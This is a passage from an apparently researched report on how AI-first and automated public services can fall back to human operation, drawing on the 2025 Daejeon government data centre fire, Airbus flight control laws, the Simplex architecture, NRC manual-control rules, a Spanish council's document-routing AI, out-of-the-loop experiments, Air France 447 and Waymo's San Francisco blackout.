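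Experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026) warned that the UAE's AI rules must move from policy documents to operational controls. For a manual fallback, that would mean naming the people who take over from each AI agent and the records they would use.

### Songdo, Hangzhou and Woven City

Smart cities are a physical counterpart to these programmes, but they have published little about failure. Songdo, a district of Incheon in South Korea, was a new development on reclaimed land, so its planners could build in computers and sensors from the start. Operators in a control centre watch traffic and security cameras, as they do in other cities. Pipes draw household rubbish from apartment buildings to central plants. Like Denver's baggage system, the pipes were meant to replace a manual method. Songdo's fallback is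 easier to arrange than Denver's was, because residents can carry bags down to the street and the rest of Incheon still uses lorries.

Hangzhou, in eastern China, added central AI control to an existing traffic system. In 2016, the city and Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, introduced the City Brain, which analyses traffic camera images, adjusts signal timing and alerts the police to accidents. The city had signals and traffic police long before, and an officer can still direct cars at a junction. However, officers could not do this at every junction at once or coordinate signals across the city by hand as the software does.

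Woven City, which Toyota built on the site of a former car factory near Mount Fuji, is the closest of the three to an AI-first town. Its first residents moved in in September 2025. Toyota uses the town to test self-driving vehicles, delivery robots and other products on residents. The company controls the site and can stop a trial, which makes failures there much less dangerous than on a public road. The town is also small and new, so even a perfect record there would be weak evidence about a city of a million people.

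None of the three appears to have published a failure review as detailed as the one on Vancouver's SkyTrain. They show which physical tasks have an obvious manual substitute, but not how well people would perform it.

### The Daejeon fire

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at the National Information Resources Service, a state-run data centre in Daejeon, while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries that belonged to the backup power supply. It burned for almost 22 hours and destroyed some of the centre's computers.

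*Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025) reported that the fire had directly damaged 96 core systems. The government at first counted 647 stopped systems. According to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*, staff began restarting the 551 undamaged ones in sequence, checking each service as they went. On 9 October, 13 days after the fire, the government corrected the total to 709. Since it took almost two weeks to count the systems it had lost, the government probably did not have a manual procedure ready for each of them.

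Just before Chuseok, a major Korean holiday, the outage affected Government24, the main portal for public services, and the post office's delivery and financial systems. It also affected the customs, police and fire agencies, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea restores some services after data centre fire* (2025). People had trouble using mobile identity cards and booking cremations, and companies could not use the government's procurement system. The South China Morning Post showed a machine for issuing official documents in Seoul with a notice that the fire had put it out of order. People who tried the machine because the website was down could therefore be stopped by the same failure.

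The officials who would have had to run a manual fallback also lost files and email in the same fire that made the fallback necessary. Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports that the fire destroyed G-Drive, the cloud storage that public officials used for work, which had no backup. Government email stopped, and officials used private messaging apps until it returned.

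Government officials first estimated that restoring the 96 damaged systems would take up to a month, but the last systems returned after 95 days. The figures below come from the South China Morning Post, w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) and four Asia Business Daily reports: *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*, *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored*, *Full Restoration of National Information Resources Daejeon Center Systems Completed* and its report on the final recovery.

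| Date in 2025 | Days after the fire | Systems working again |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 3 | 62 of 647 |
| 9 October | 13 | about 193 of 709 |
| 17 October | 21 | 357 of 709 |
| 23 October | 27 | about 450 of 709 |
| 14 November | 49 | 696 of 709 |
| 30 December | 95 | all 709 |

The government graded its systems by importance. After three weeks, 31 of the 40 first-grade systems (77.5%) were working, compared with about 40% of those in the fourth and lowest grade, so the government seems to have used the grades to set the order of repair. The nine first-grade systems still down would have needed a fallback that could last far longer than a day or two.

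The table counts computers, so it doesn't show how much work staff managed to do without them. The clearest record of that concerns infectious diseases. Doctors in South Korea report cases to local health centres, which normally pass them on through a national computer system. The fire stopped this system for a month, and the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency replaced it with several simpler methods:

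- For the most urgent diseases, such as Middle East respiratory syndrome, doctors and health centres telephoned the agency's existing 1339 call centre.
- For the next two classes, hospitals and clinics telephoned or faxed the health centres, whose staff typed the essential facts into an online form on a commercial service.
- For diseases that the agency tracks through a sample of clinics, such as influenza, the clinics uploaded a standard spreadsheet each week.

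The agency had the online forms working within 24 hours. It asked for a patient's age range but not a name or identity number, which made the forms quicker to fill in and safer to keep on an outside service. Analysts checked the entries, and regional offices telephoned the health centres when something needed confirming.

When the national system returned on 28 October, health centres entered the official reports from the outage. The agency then compared the figures for 21 diseases and found that the temporary forms had recorded 3,913 cases, about 5% fewer than the 4,098 in the restored system. The shortfall was proportionally larger for hepatitis C, with 350 cases instead of 401. Some of the difference probably came from laboratory results that arrived later. The agency also reported a correlation of 0.99 between the totals for each disease, but chickenpox is so much more common than cholera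 that even a fairly poor count would produce a high correlation.

This is good evidence that a simpler service can work for a month, but the health centres had a far lighter load than the imagined benefits office would face. The cases in the comparison came to roughly 125 a day across about 260 centres, or one every two days at each. The agency also didn't formally measure response times during the outage, so the figures can't show whether it noticed outbreaks more slowly.

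After the fire, the government concentrated on preventing another long outage. It promised stricter safety standards for public data centres, duplicate systems and real-time backups. For the following year, the National Assembly approved 49 billion won for emergency recovery equipment and a move to private cloud services, and added 343.4 billion won to improve disaster recovery and gradually relocate the ageing Daejeon centre. Asia Business Daily's account of the changes doesn't mention counters, paper forms or manual drills. By late October, police had booked five people for professional negligence, w.media reported.

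### Why the fire is only a partial test

South Korea's digital-first government relied on computers to store records, receive applications and communicate. The fire took those tools away, but people still knew how to do the work. Doctors could still recognise measles, and health centre staff knew which facts the disease agency needed. In an AI-first service, the failure would also remove the AI that made the ordinary decisions, and the remaining staff might never have made them. An AI-first service with the same preparation would therefore probably do worse than the disease agency did.

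In another way the fire was harsher than many AI failures would be. If a supplier withdraws a model, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026, the databases, email and telephones may keep working, so caseworkers who know how to decide a claim could open the files and start. The Korean officials who lost G-Drive might know what to do and still have no file to work from. An AI-first government has to prepare for losing its model, for losing its files, and for a data centre fire that destroys access to both at once.

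The fire also made it clear when the failure began. If an agent had been degrading unnoticed, staff would have to correct its past decisions while making new ones by hand. Deciding when to restart it would also be harder. Korean technicians could test whether a repaired system worked as it had before the fire, but an authority that had stopped an agent for making bad decisions would need to check that its decisions had improved.

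The Gulf governments' preference for sovereign infrastructure addresses only some of these risks. It may protect a service from a foreign order to cut off its data, but the Daejeon centre was state-run and inside the country, and a battery fire still damaged it. The damage was worse because many agencies' systems were in one place. Abu Dhabi and the UAE may well have second sites for their platforms, but the announcements don't describe any.

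The Korean disease agency got its reports through because the telephone line and online forms did not depend on the damaged data centre. An AI-first government could copy this fairly cheaply by keeping short forms and a recent list of open cases on a separate service.

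## How can a computer-controlled service lose functions in steps instead of all at once?

The Daejeon fire stopped hundreds of systems at once, and the disease agency had to set up most of its simpler service afterwards. Designers can do this work in advance by dividing a service into functions, deciding which ones it can do without, and preparing degraded modes, which are planned ways of running with fewer functions or lower output. Engineers call the result graceful degradation.

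Airbus airliners are a well-documented example. They resemble an AI-first service more closely than most older automation does, because Airbus designed them around computers. But their software follows fixed rules, so any lesson for AI is an inference.

### Airbus control laws

On older airliners, mechanical parts carry the pilot's movements to the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot moves a sidestick, and computers work out the intended manoeuvre and send electrical signals to the devices that move the control surfaces. Airbus has built airliners this way since the A320 entered service in 1988.

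A control law is the set of rules that the computers use to turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, the computers also keep the aircraft within its limits. They stop the nose from rising more than 30 degrees and keep the wing below the angle at which it would stall, or lose much of its lift, however hard the pilot pulls back. They limit the bank to 67 degrees, even when the pilot pushes the stick fully to one side. They also adjust the trim, the setting of the tail that holds the aircraft level without pressure on the stick.

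When equipment fails, the aircraft changes to a simpler law. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, describes the steps for the A330:

| Law | Typical cause | Protection lost | What the pilot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No serious fault | None | Steer, while the computers enforce the limits |
| Alternate 1 | One faulty elevator or air data unit | Limits on nose angle; automatic stall protection | Watch speed and nose angle, and recover by hand if a stall warning sounds |
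| Alternate 2 | Two faulty air data units, or both engines out | The bank limit as well, and sometimes the remaining speed and wing-angle protections | Control the roll directly and watch the bank |
| Direct | Failure of all three primary computers | All protections, and the autopilot | Fly and trim by hand |
| Mechanical backup | Temporary loss of all electrical power | Sidestick control as well | Hold the aircraft level with the trim wheel and rudder pedals while restarting the computers |

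As an Airbus aircraft loses functions, the pilot keeps some control at every step but takes on more responsibility for staying within the aircraft's limits. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, a paper by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, shows this with the three units that measure the aircraft's speed and motion. When all three work, the computers enforce the limits. When only one works, the computers can warn the pilot but can no longer prevent a mistake. When none work, the aircraft switches to direct law, which doesn't have these protections.

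AOPA, an American pilots' association, points out that the pilot's workload rises as the aircraft loses its automatic protections, and that a pilot can stall an A320 in alternate law, a backup control mode with fewer protections. Some failures also disconnect the autopilot, so pilots who were only monitoring must suddenly fly by hand with fewer safeguards. The crew of Air France 447 had to do this in 2009 before they stalled the plane and crashed.

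A manufacturer can make such a step smaller. Airbus (2023) reports that since 2020 it has made more alerts and protections available in alternate law. It also describes a backup for when the usual speed data are lost, which can calculate airspeed from the wing's angle to the air, the aircraft's weight and the load on it.

Boeing gives pilots more say over the steps. On the 777, the controls become harder to move near a limit, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed it. Pilots can also use a switch to select direct mode, even if the computers have detected no fault. An AI-first service would need a similar switch because a model that makes bad decisions may show no sign of failure.

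Airbus could make its flight controls lose functions in steps because engineers specified each control law separately. A single AI model that reads a claim form, judges eligibility and writes the letter is harder to divide, and all three functions may fail together. If designers gave each function its own software, a benefits office could keep using the software that reads forms while staff judged eligibility.

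### Backup computers

An Airbus can usually switch to another flight control computer before it has to change to a simpler control law. Each computer has two channels with different software, one that gives commands and one that checks them. If their results differ too much, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over almost instantly. On the A340-600, four computers can control the aircraft's pitch, and any one is enough. Traverse and colleagues explain that three would meet the safety targets. The fourth lets an airline take off with one already broken. A manual fallback needs a similar margin. If a benefits office needs all twelve of its staff to run services by hand in an emergency, the fallback won't work when one of them is on holiday.

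Airbus also uses two types of computer, with different processors and software. The engineers consider the secondary type more robust because it has fewer functions. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose, and both main elevator and aileron computers stopped. A batch of these computers contained a component that could not tolerate the full temperature range in its specification. On an A340 flight, a peculiar fault in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. In both cases, the different design of the secondary computers helped keep the system available.

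This difference is becoming harder to maintain. Fewer companies now make electronic components, so two teams that choose their parts independently may choose the same ones. Airbus therefore has the teams agree to choose different parts. An authority that buys AI from two vendors faces a similar risk if both rent the same underlying model, and it would have to ask them whether they do.

### The Simplex architecture

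Airbus computers mostly change control laws after detecting a fault in a computer or sensor. This would not be enough for an AI controller, which can choose a dangerous action while all its equipment works properly. The Simplex architecture addresses this problem by monitoring whether the system is heading toward an unsafe state. The computer scientist Lui Sha, who developed it with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, explained the reasoning in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

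A Simplex system has two controllers. The complex one performs better, but nobody can fully verify it. The simple one performs less well, but engineers have checked it thoroughly. A third component, the decision logic, lets the complex controller act only while the simple one could still recover the system. This depends on three definitions:

- The safe set, S, contains every state of the system that the operator can accept.
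- The recoverable region, R, is the part of S from which the simple controller can keep the system inside S from then on.
- The switching rule lets the complex controller act for the next interval only if every state it could reach in that time lies inside R. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

If the system starts inside R, the rule keeps it there, so the simple controller can always take over successfully.

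For example, a driverless shuttle approaches an obstacle at 10 metres per second, and its simple controller applies the brakes, which slow it by 2 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 100 ÷ 4 = 25 metres. If the shuttle is only 20 metres from the obstacle, it is still in the safe set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the recoverable region and will crash whatever the simple controller does.

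The decision logic has to act before the shuttle comes within 25 metres of the obstacle. Suppose it checks every half second, and the complex controller could accelerate the shuttle by 1 metre per second every second. Before the next check, the shuttle could travel another 5.1 metres and reach 10.5 metres per second. It would then need 27.6 metres to stop, so the simple controller should take over if the obstacle is less than about 33 metres away.

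This guarantee holds only if the figures behind it are correct. If ice halves the braking rate, the stopping distance doubles to 50 metres and the 33-metre rule fails. Braking may also be the wrong thing for a simple controller to do. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on AI-controlled robots and other machines, points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

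The same reasoning can set limits for the imagined benefits office, where 100 urgent claims arrive each day and the twelve staff can decide 120 if they do nothing else. If managers decide that the queue of urgent claims must never exceed 240, or two days' work, the safe set is any queue up to that size. If the staff need a day to start working by hand, another 100 claims arrive before they begin, so the recoverable region ends at 140. If managers check the queue only once a day, the AI could fail just after a check, and 100 more claims could accumulate before the next one. They should therefore switch to manual work whenever the queue exceeds 40 at the daily check.

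This rule would detect an AI that stops or slows down, but not one that decides every claim promptly and wrongly, because the queue would stay short. The office would also need a limit on a second measure, such as the error rate in a random sample of decisions. People are less predictable than a verified program, so the office would need to test the figure of 120 claims a day before relying on it.

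Sha used the Boeing 777, whose secondary control laws came from the older 747, as an example of the general approach. Boeing therefore had a simple controller with a long record, but an AI-first service has no such predecessor.

### Manual controls in nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects nuclear plants with digital safety systems to keep a way for operators to act without those systems. It adopted this policy in 1993 in response to the staff paper SECY-93-087, and approved a revised version in May 2023 in response to SECY-22-0076. Revision 9 of the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains how its staff should review a plant's design against the revised policy.

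The policy's fourth point concerns manual control. The main control room must have displays and controls with which operators can start the most important safety functions and see whether they are working. For the reactors now in operation, examples of these functions are:

- controlling the nuclear reaction
- removing heat from the core
- keeping enough coolant in the reactor
- isolating the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor
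- keeping the containment intact.

The manual controls must work at "system level", so that an operator can start a whole safety function without setting each pump and valve separately. They must also be independent of the digital system and different enough from it that the same fault is unlikely to disable both.

But they don't have to be hardwired or meet the strict standards for safety-grade equipment. An applicant may propose a different approach if the plant's design is comparably safe. Another digital device could therefore qualify if it doesn't share the main system's weaknesses.

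The NRC insists on independence because, apart from a few simple designs, nobody can test a digital system completely. Plants have several copies of their safety equipment, but a hidden defect in identical software can disable every copy or start equipment when it isn't needed. Digital systems also often share networks, controllers, power supplies and display screens, so reviewers must look for connections between equipment that used to be separate.

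Reviewers consider how serious each failure would be, so they examine the system that shuts down the reactor more rigorously than the chiller that cools the control room. If the chiller fails, staff have other ways to manage the temperature and can shut down the plant if they must. This is reasonable as long as they notice the heat in time. A minor system can disable a major one, as happened on the A320 that lost two computers after an air-conditioning failure.

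An authority with an AI-first service could begin as the NRC does, with a short list of functions that must keep working. A benefits office might list continuing existing payments, deciding urgent claims and stopping payments that are clearly wrong. It could then give staff a way to do each one without the AI or anything the AI depends on. Large AI models are also too complex to test completely, so the case for independent controls seems at least as strong for them. However, benefits offices work more slowly than reactors and can correct many of their errors.

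The American rules may change again. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that the agency published in July 2026. In November, *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) reported that the NRC wanted to remove perceived barriers to digital upgrades of important safety systems. That draft does not change the technical position on manual controls, which is a separate document. If it leads more plants to replace older equipment with digital systems, more of them will depend on the independence of their manual controls.

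### Why shared causes matter so much

Common-cause failures can make a backup worth much less than its own reliability suggests. A short formula shows by how much:

P(service lost) = P(AI fails) × P(fallback fails given that AI failed)

Suppose the AI has a 0.1 chance of a serious failure in a given year, and the fallback has a 0.1 chance of failing when staff need it. The chance of losing the service that year is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or once in a hundred years on average. If the AI and the fallback share a power supply or network, the fallback is more likely to fail when the AI does. If that raises the fallback's chance of failing to 0.5, the chance of losing the service is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or once in twenty years. These figures are invented, but an authority can underestimate its real risk in the same way. If it tests its fallback on an ordinary day, with the power and network working, it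 measures 0.1 and may never discover that the chance of failure is 0.5 when the AI is down.

Shared causes can produce that 0.5 even if they account for fewer than half of AI failures. Suppose four in nine AI failures come from an event that always disables the fallback too, and the fallback fails one time in ten after the others. The second term is then 4/9 + (5/9 × 0.1) = 0.5. Better training would help only with the other five in nine, so even perfect staff would reduce the chance of losing the service only from 0.05 to about 0.044. Moving the fallback to a separate power supply and network could bring it down to 0.01.

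Shared causes of failure can be hard to find. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists software, communication, calibration and power as things that apparently separate components may share. In Vancouver, the control room's telephones, radio and screens all depended on one electrical supply. For an AI-first office, the list should also include login systems, cloud storage and the contract with the AI supplier. If staff sign in through the company that provides the model, a dispute with that company could lock them out of the case files on the day they have to start working by hand.

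### Degraded modes in casework

An office can scale back an AI system in steps by changing how much of the work the system may finish on its own. ERREKA, which uses AI to sort incoming documents for the provincial council of Gipuzkoa in northern Spain, already has settings for this. The council receives more than 1.6 million requests and other documents a year. According to Kum, in *Spanish local body turns to AI*, staff used to classify as many as 100,000 of them by hand, which took 8,300 hours, or the full-time work of five people. About 8% of cases involved errors or reassignments.

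ERREKA went live in October 2025, after a seven-month pilot in which it processed more than 19,000 entries alongside the normal workflow. It routes each document according to how confident the model is about where it belongs. High-confidence documents go straight to a department, medium-confidence ones go to an employee who can approve the suggestion with one click, and staff sort low-confidence ones in the usual way. ERREKA classifies nearly 80% of entries automatically, and its overall accuracy is 93.4%. It was added to an existing service, so Gipuzkoa still has a manual process to return to.

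The council could use the confidence bands as a plan for failure, though Kum doesn't describe them that way. If errors began to rise, it could raise the confidence a document needs before the AI may route it, which would widen the manual band. The table below illustrates this for 100,000 documents a year. It assumes five minutes to sort a document by hand, which matches the council's figures, and half a minute for a one-click approval, which is a guess. The shares in the first three rows are also invented, except for the 80%.

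| Mode | Routed by AI | One-click approval | Sorted by hand | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 12% | 8% | 0.5 |
| Cautious | 50% | 20% | 30% | 1.6 |
| Restricted | None | 40% | 60% | 3.2 |
| AI off | None | None | 100% | 5.0 |

Two people could run the cautious mode indefinitely, but in restricted mode they would fall behind by about 100 documents each working day. The council would then have to find more staff or decide which documents could wait, and it could make both arrangements before a failure.

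The steps also change what staff do. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish between supervising a system that acts on its own but can be overridden and approving each action before it happens. They argue that operators of critical infrastructure may need to switch between the two as conditions change. Restricted mode would move staff to the second role, because no document would move without a person's approval. But one-click approval is a weak check if people click without reading, and Bainbridge's doubts about monitoring suggest that many eventually would.

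In *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, do Nascimento points out that with systems like ERREKA, the average case can get faster while the cases left to people get slower. The slower cases may involve people with unusual documents, varying incomes or less common ways of writing. He recommends that agencies set a maximum age for cases in the queue and decide in advance when to add staff, change the confidence threshold or pause the automation. Lowering the threshold shortens the queue by letting the AI decide more cases, which is dangerous if the queue grew because managers had stopped trusting the AI. An office in a degraded mode should therefore add staff or postpone less urgent work first.

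do Nascimento also proposes a "safe-hold" rule, under which nobody normally loses a benefit or misses a legal deadline while a case waits for a person. This gives the staff more time. It works less well for someone who has just applied and has no payment to protect.

Confidence bands can fail as a fallback because the model produces the confidence score itself. A model that has begun to make errors may be as confident as before, and raising the threshold would then not catch them. Staff should therefore also check a random sample of the documents that the AI routes with high confidence. The council's developers are working on semi-automatic retraining, and they would need to check the thresholds after each new version because the same score may correspond to a different error rate.

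If the model stops completely, there are no confidence scores and the office drops from normal to "AI off" in one step. The intermediate modes help when the AI is getting worse or has become less trustworthy, but not in an outage like Daejeon's, when the council would need to find four or five trained people quickly. Staff keep some of their skill by sorting 8% of the documents by hand, but those are the difficult ones, so they might be slow at first with ordinary documents.

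### Beyond the planned steps

Control laws, switching rules and confidence bands depend on someone having foreseen the kind of failure that occurs. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how organisations cope with surprises, calls a system's ability to adapt further when events go beyond the plan "graceful extensibility". Its opposite is brittleness, in which a system performs well up to its limits and then collapses quickly.

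In *The Theory of Graceful Extensibility* (2018), Woods starts from the fact that every team or machine has a limited capacity to adapt. As demands grow, it approaches saturation, the point where it can't respond to anything more. To keep going, it needs to notice this early and draw on others with spare capacity. Managers should therefore monitor a service's spare capacity as well as its performance. A benefits office that decides every claim on time with all its staff fully occupied looks efficient, but it can't handle unexpected demands.

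The Korean disease agency extended its capacity in this way when it built its online forms, and so did SkyTrain's staff when they found a faster way to return trains to automatic control. The London Ambulance Service could get little help on New Year's Day 2017 because neighbouring services were nearly at capacity themselves. An agreement to share staff helps little if the partner is overloaded on the same day.

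Extensibility is much harder to test than a control law. An engineer can check whether an aircraft enters alternate law when two sensors fail, but nobody can list the surprises a team should be able to handle. Observers often recognise extensibility only after a team has coped with a surprise. Managers could also use extensibility as an excuse not to plan the ordinary fallback and to trust the staff to improvise.

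Improvisation also depends on experience. Sharma and Pursiainen describe people in a crisis as drawing selectively on what they have done before, while stress and too much information narrow their attention. Staff in an AI-first service may have little experience of ordinary cases, so the service would depend more on its planned steps. Its designers would also have to give staff regular practice with ordinary cases, spare hours, and permission to depart from the written procedure when it doesn't fit.

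## Can people take over in time?

An aircraft that drops to a simpler control law needs a pilot who can fly it, and an office that switches off its AI needs staff who can decide claims. Both depend on a takeover, the transfer of control from an automated system to a person. That person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what state the system has left things in, and act. The takeover succeeds only if there is enough time for all of this:

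time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until serious harm

Suppose the AI in the benefits office stops on a Monday morning, and tenants will start to miss their rent on Friday morning if they aren't paid. If staff notice within an hour, take a day to find out which claims are open and need two days to pay the urgent ones, they finish with almost a day to spare. If the AI instead keeps running and underpays people for a week before anyone notices, tenants start to miss their rent before staff begin correcting the payments.

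When one team looks after many machines, the time needed to take over also includes the wait until somebody is free. That wait can be long, as driverless taxi companies in San Francisco and Wuhan have shown.

### Experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem

Since Bainbridge's paper, researchers have tested the out-of-the-loop problem in experiments. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task and the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. They varied how much control people kept, then made the expert system fail. They measured how long people took to decide without it and how well they understood what was happening and what it meant (their situation awareness).

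People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the expert system failed. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while it was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. If so, telling staff to pay closer attention would not solve the problem. A caseworker who reads in the AI's letter that an award is £90 a week may not know why it is that amount, which they would know if they had worked it out themselves.

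Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments of this kind in a 2014 meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when a machine does more of a given stage of the work or takes on later stages. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for exact opposites to +1 for a perfect match.

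| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine work and worsen recovery, but the results varied a lot between experiments. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the correlation (tau) between degree of automation and recovery performance was −0.84. In a later experiment, reported in Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), it was close to zero, and participants were more aware of the situation at higher degrees of automation.

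The trade-off looked steepest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. Six experiments included that change, but only two of them measured recovery, with an average tau of −0.90. Both were by a group that included Onnasch and a co-author of the meta-analysis. In an AI-first service the machine chooses the action by definition, so this would be the most important result for public services if the evidence were stronger.

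The figures also can't show how many seconds or days a takeover needs, because the method records only whether a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. Most participants were also students. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so a laboratory result may not carry over to a control room. This is a good reason not to plan a staffing rota from the meta-analysis, but a weaker reason to ignore the direction of the effect, which agrees with what Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

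Research on newer AI has looked more at how people supervise it than at how they take over from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which programmers became mentally distant from the code their AI agents wrote, and then struggled to find and fix even simple faults. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated permission requests stop reading them. Neither finding measures how long somebody needs to resume a service after its AI stops. Research on partly automated cars, which drivers must supervise, is mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) cites some earlier studies in which the automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, and others in which the workload was about the same as in manual driving. The claim that the out-of-the-loop problem would affect a benefits office is still inferred from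 older experiments.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its pilots had more than four minutes between the autopilot's disconnection and the crash. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, gives this sequence in Universal Time:

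| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit to rest, with two co-pilots at the controls. |
| 2:10:05 | Ice crystals have probably blocked the airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnects, and the pilot flying says that he has the controls. He soon pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:51 | A stall warning starts to sound continuously. |
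| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Seconds later the warning stops, after 54 seconds. |
| 2:14:28 | The recording ends. The nose is still 16 degrees up, and the aircraft is falling at almost 11,000 feet per minute. |

The crew noticed the failure almost at once. One pilot took the controls within seconds, and the other identified the lost airspeed 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. They took over quickly enough, but the takeover failed in other ways.

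The pilots did not understand what was happening. The change to alternate law had removed the automatic protection against a stall, and the pilot's inputs then stalled the aircraft. Flight Safety Foundation notes that the pilots never carried out the checklist for unreliable airspeed. They either took the stall warnings for false alarms or mistook the aircraft's shaking for a sign of flying too fast. The remedy for excessive speed is close to the opposite of the remedy for a stall, so the wrong diagnosis led directly to the wrong action. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the investigators concluded that confusion and failing teamwork made each other worse until the crew suffered a "total loss of cognitive control".

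The aircraft gave the pilots poor information. An A330 does not directly display the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, which determines whether it stalls. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle readings and the stall warning stopped, even though the stall had worsened. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning could start again.

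The captain had far more experience than either co-pilot, but he had missed the first minute and a half. He came back to instruments that made little sense and colleagues who could not explain what had happened. Experienced caseworkers who arrive at an office during a failure would have a milder version of his problem. They would know how to decide a claim, but not which claims the AI had already paid or when its decisions started going wrong.

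Air France 447 shows that training, two qualified pilots and several minutes are not always enough for people to take over safely from the autopilot. A single crash can't show how often trained people fail at this, and other crews of similar Airbus aircraft had lost their airspeed readings in flight and kept control.

### Waymo in San Francisco

A pilot takes over one aircraft, whereas a driverless taxi company expects a small remote team to help a whole fleet. Operators planned these fleets without drivers from the outset, so their failures are direct evidence about AI-first services, unlike failures in retrofitted ones. However, the operators are private businesses, and a city can manage without one taxi company more easily than without benefit payments.

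Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Its cars drive themselves but send remote staff a request for help when their software can't determine what to do. The staff advise the car but don't steer it. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half of the staff work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* adds that only a response team in the United States can move a stopped car.

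On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In some cases, a car first sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

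Waymo (2026) later described the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. Signals began to fail at about noon, and the staff kept up for some hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions in already bad traffic. The company suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to fetch it. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the slow answers. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted.

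*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the fire, police and emergency departments, identifies 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In one, a stopped Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire, and one bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believes it missed many other incidents because its staff were too busy to record them.

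Emergency dispatchers could call a special Waymo line to have a car moved. Between about 3 and 8 p.m. they made 31 calls, which took two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road, as he recounted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The company should have expected this problem, because in June 2025 dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same line without an effective response, until the mayor sent a text message.

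Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Suspending a taxi service stops new trips, but somebody still has to get the cars off the street, and the blackout made that harder. Waymo had lost power at its own facilities and had begun calling cars back at about 3 p.m. The blackout also increased the demand for help and slowed the traffic that recovery crews had to drive through.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The evidence mostly supports him, because the driving software could handle dark signals, but the cars sent more requests than the fallback could handle. The design of the cars also contributed, since engineers had decided when a car should send a request and where it should wait for the answer.

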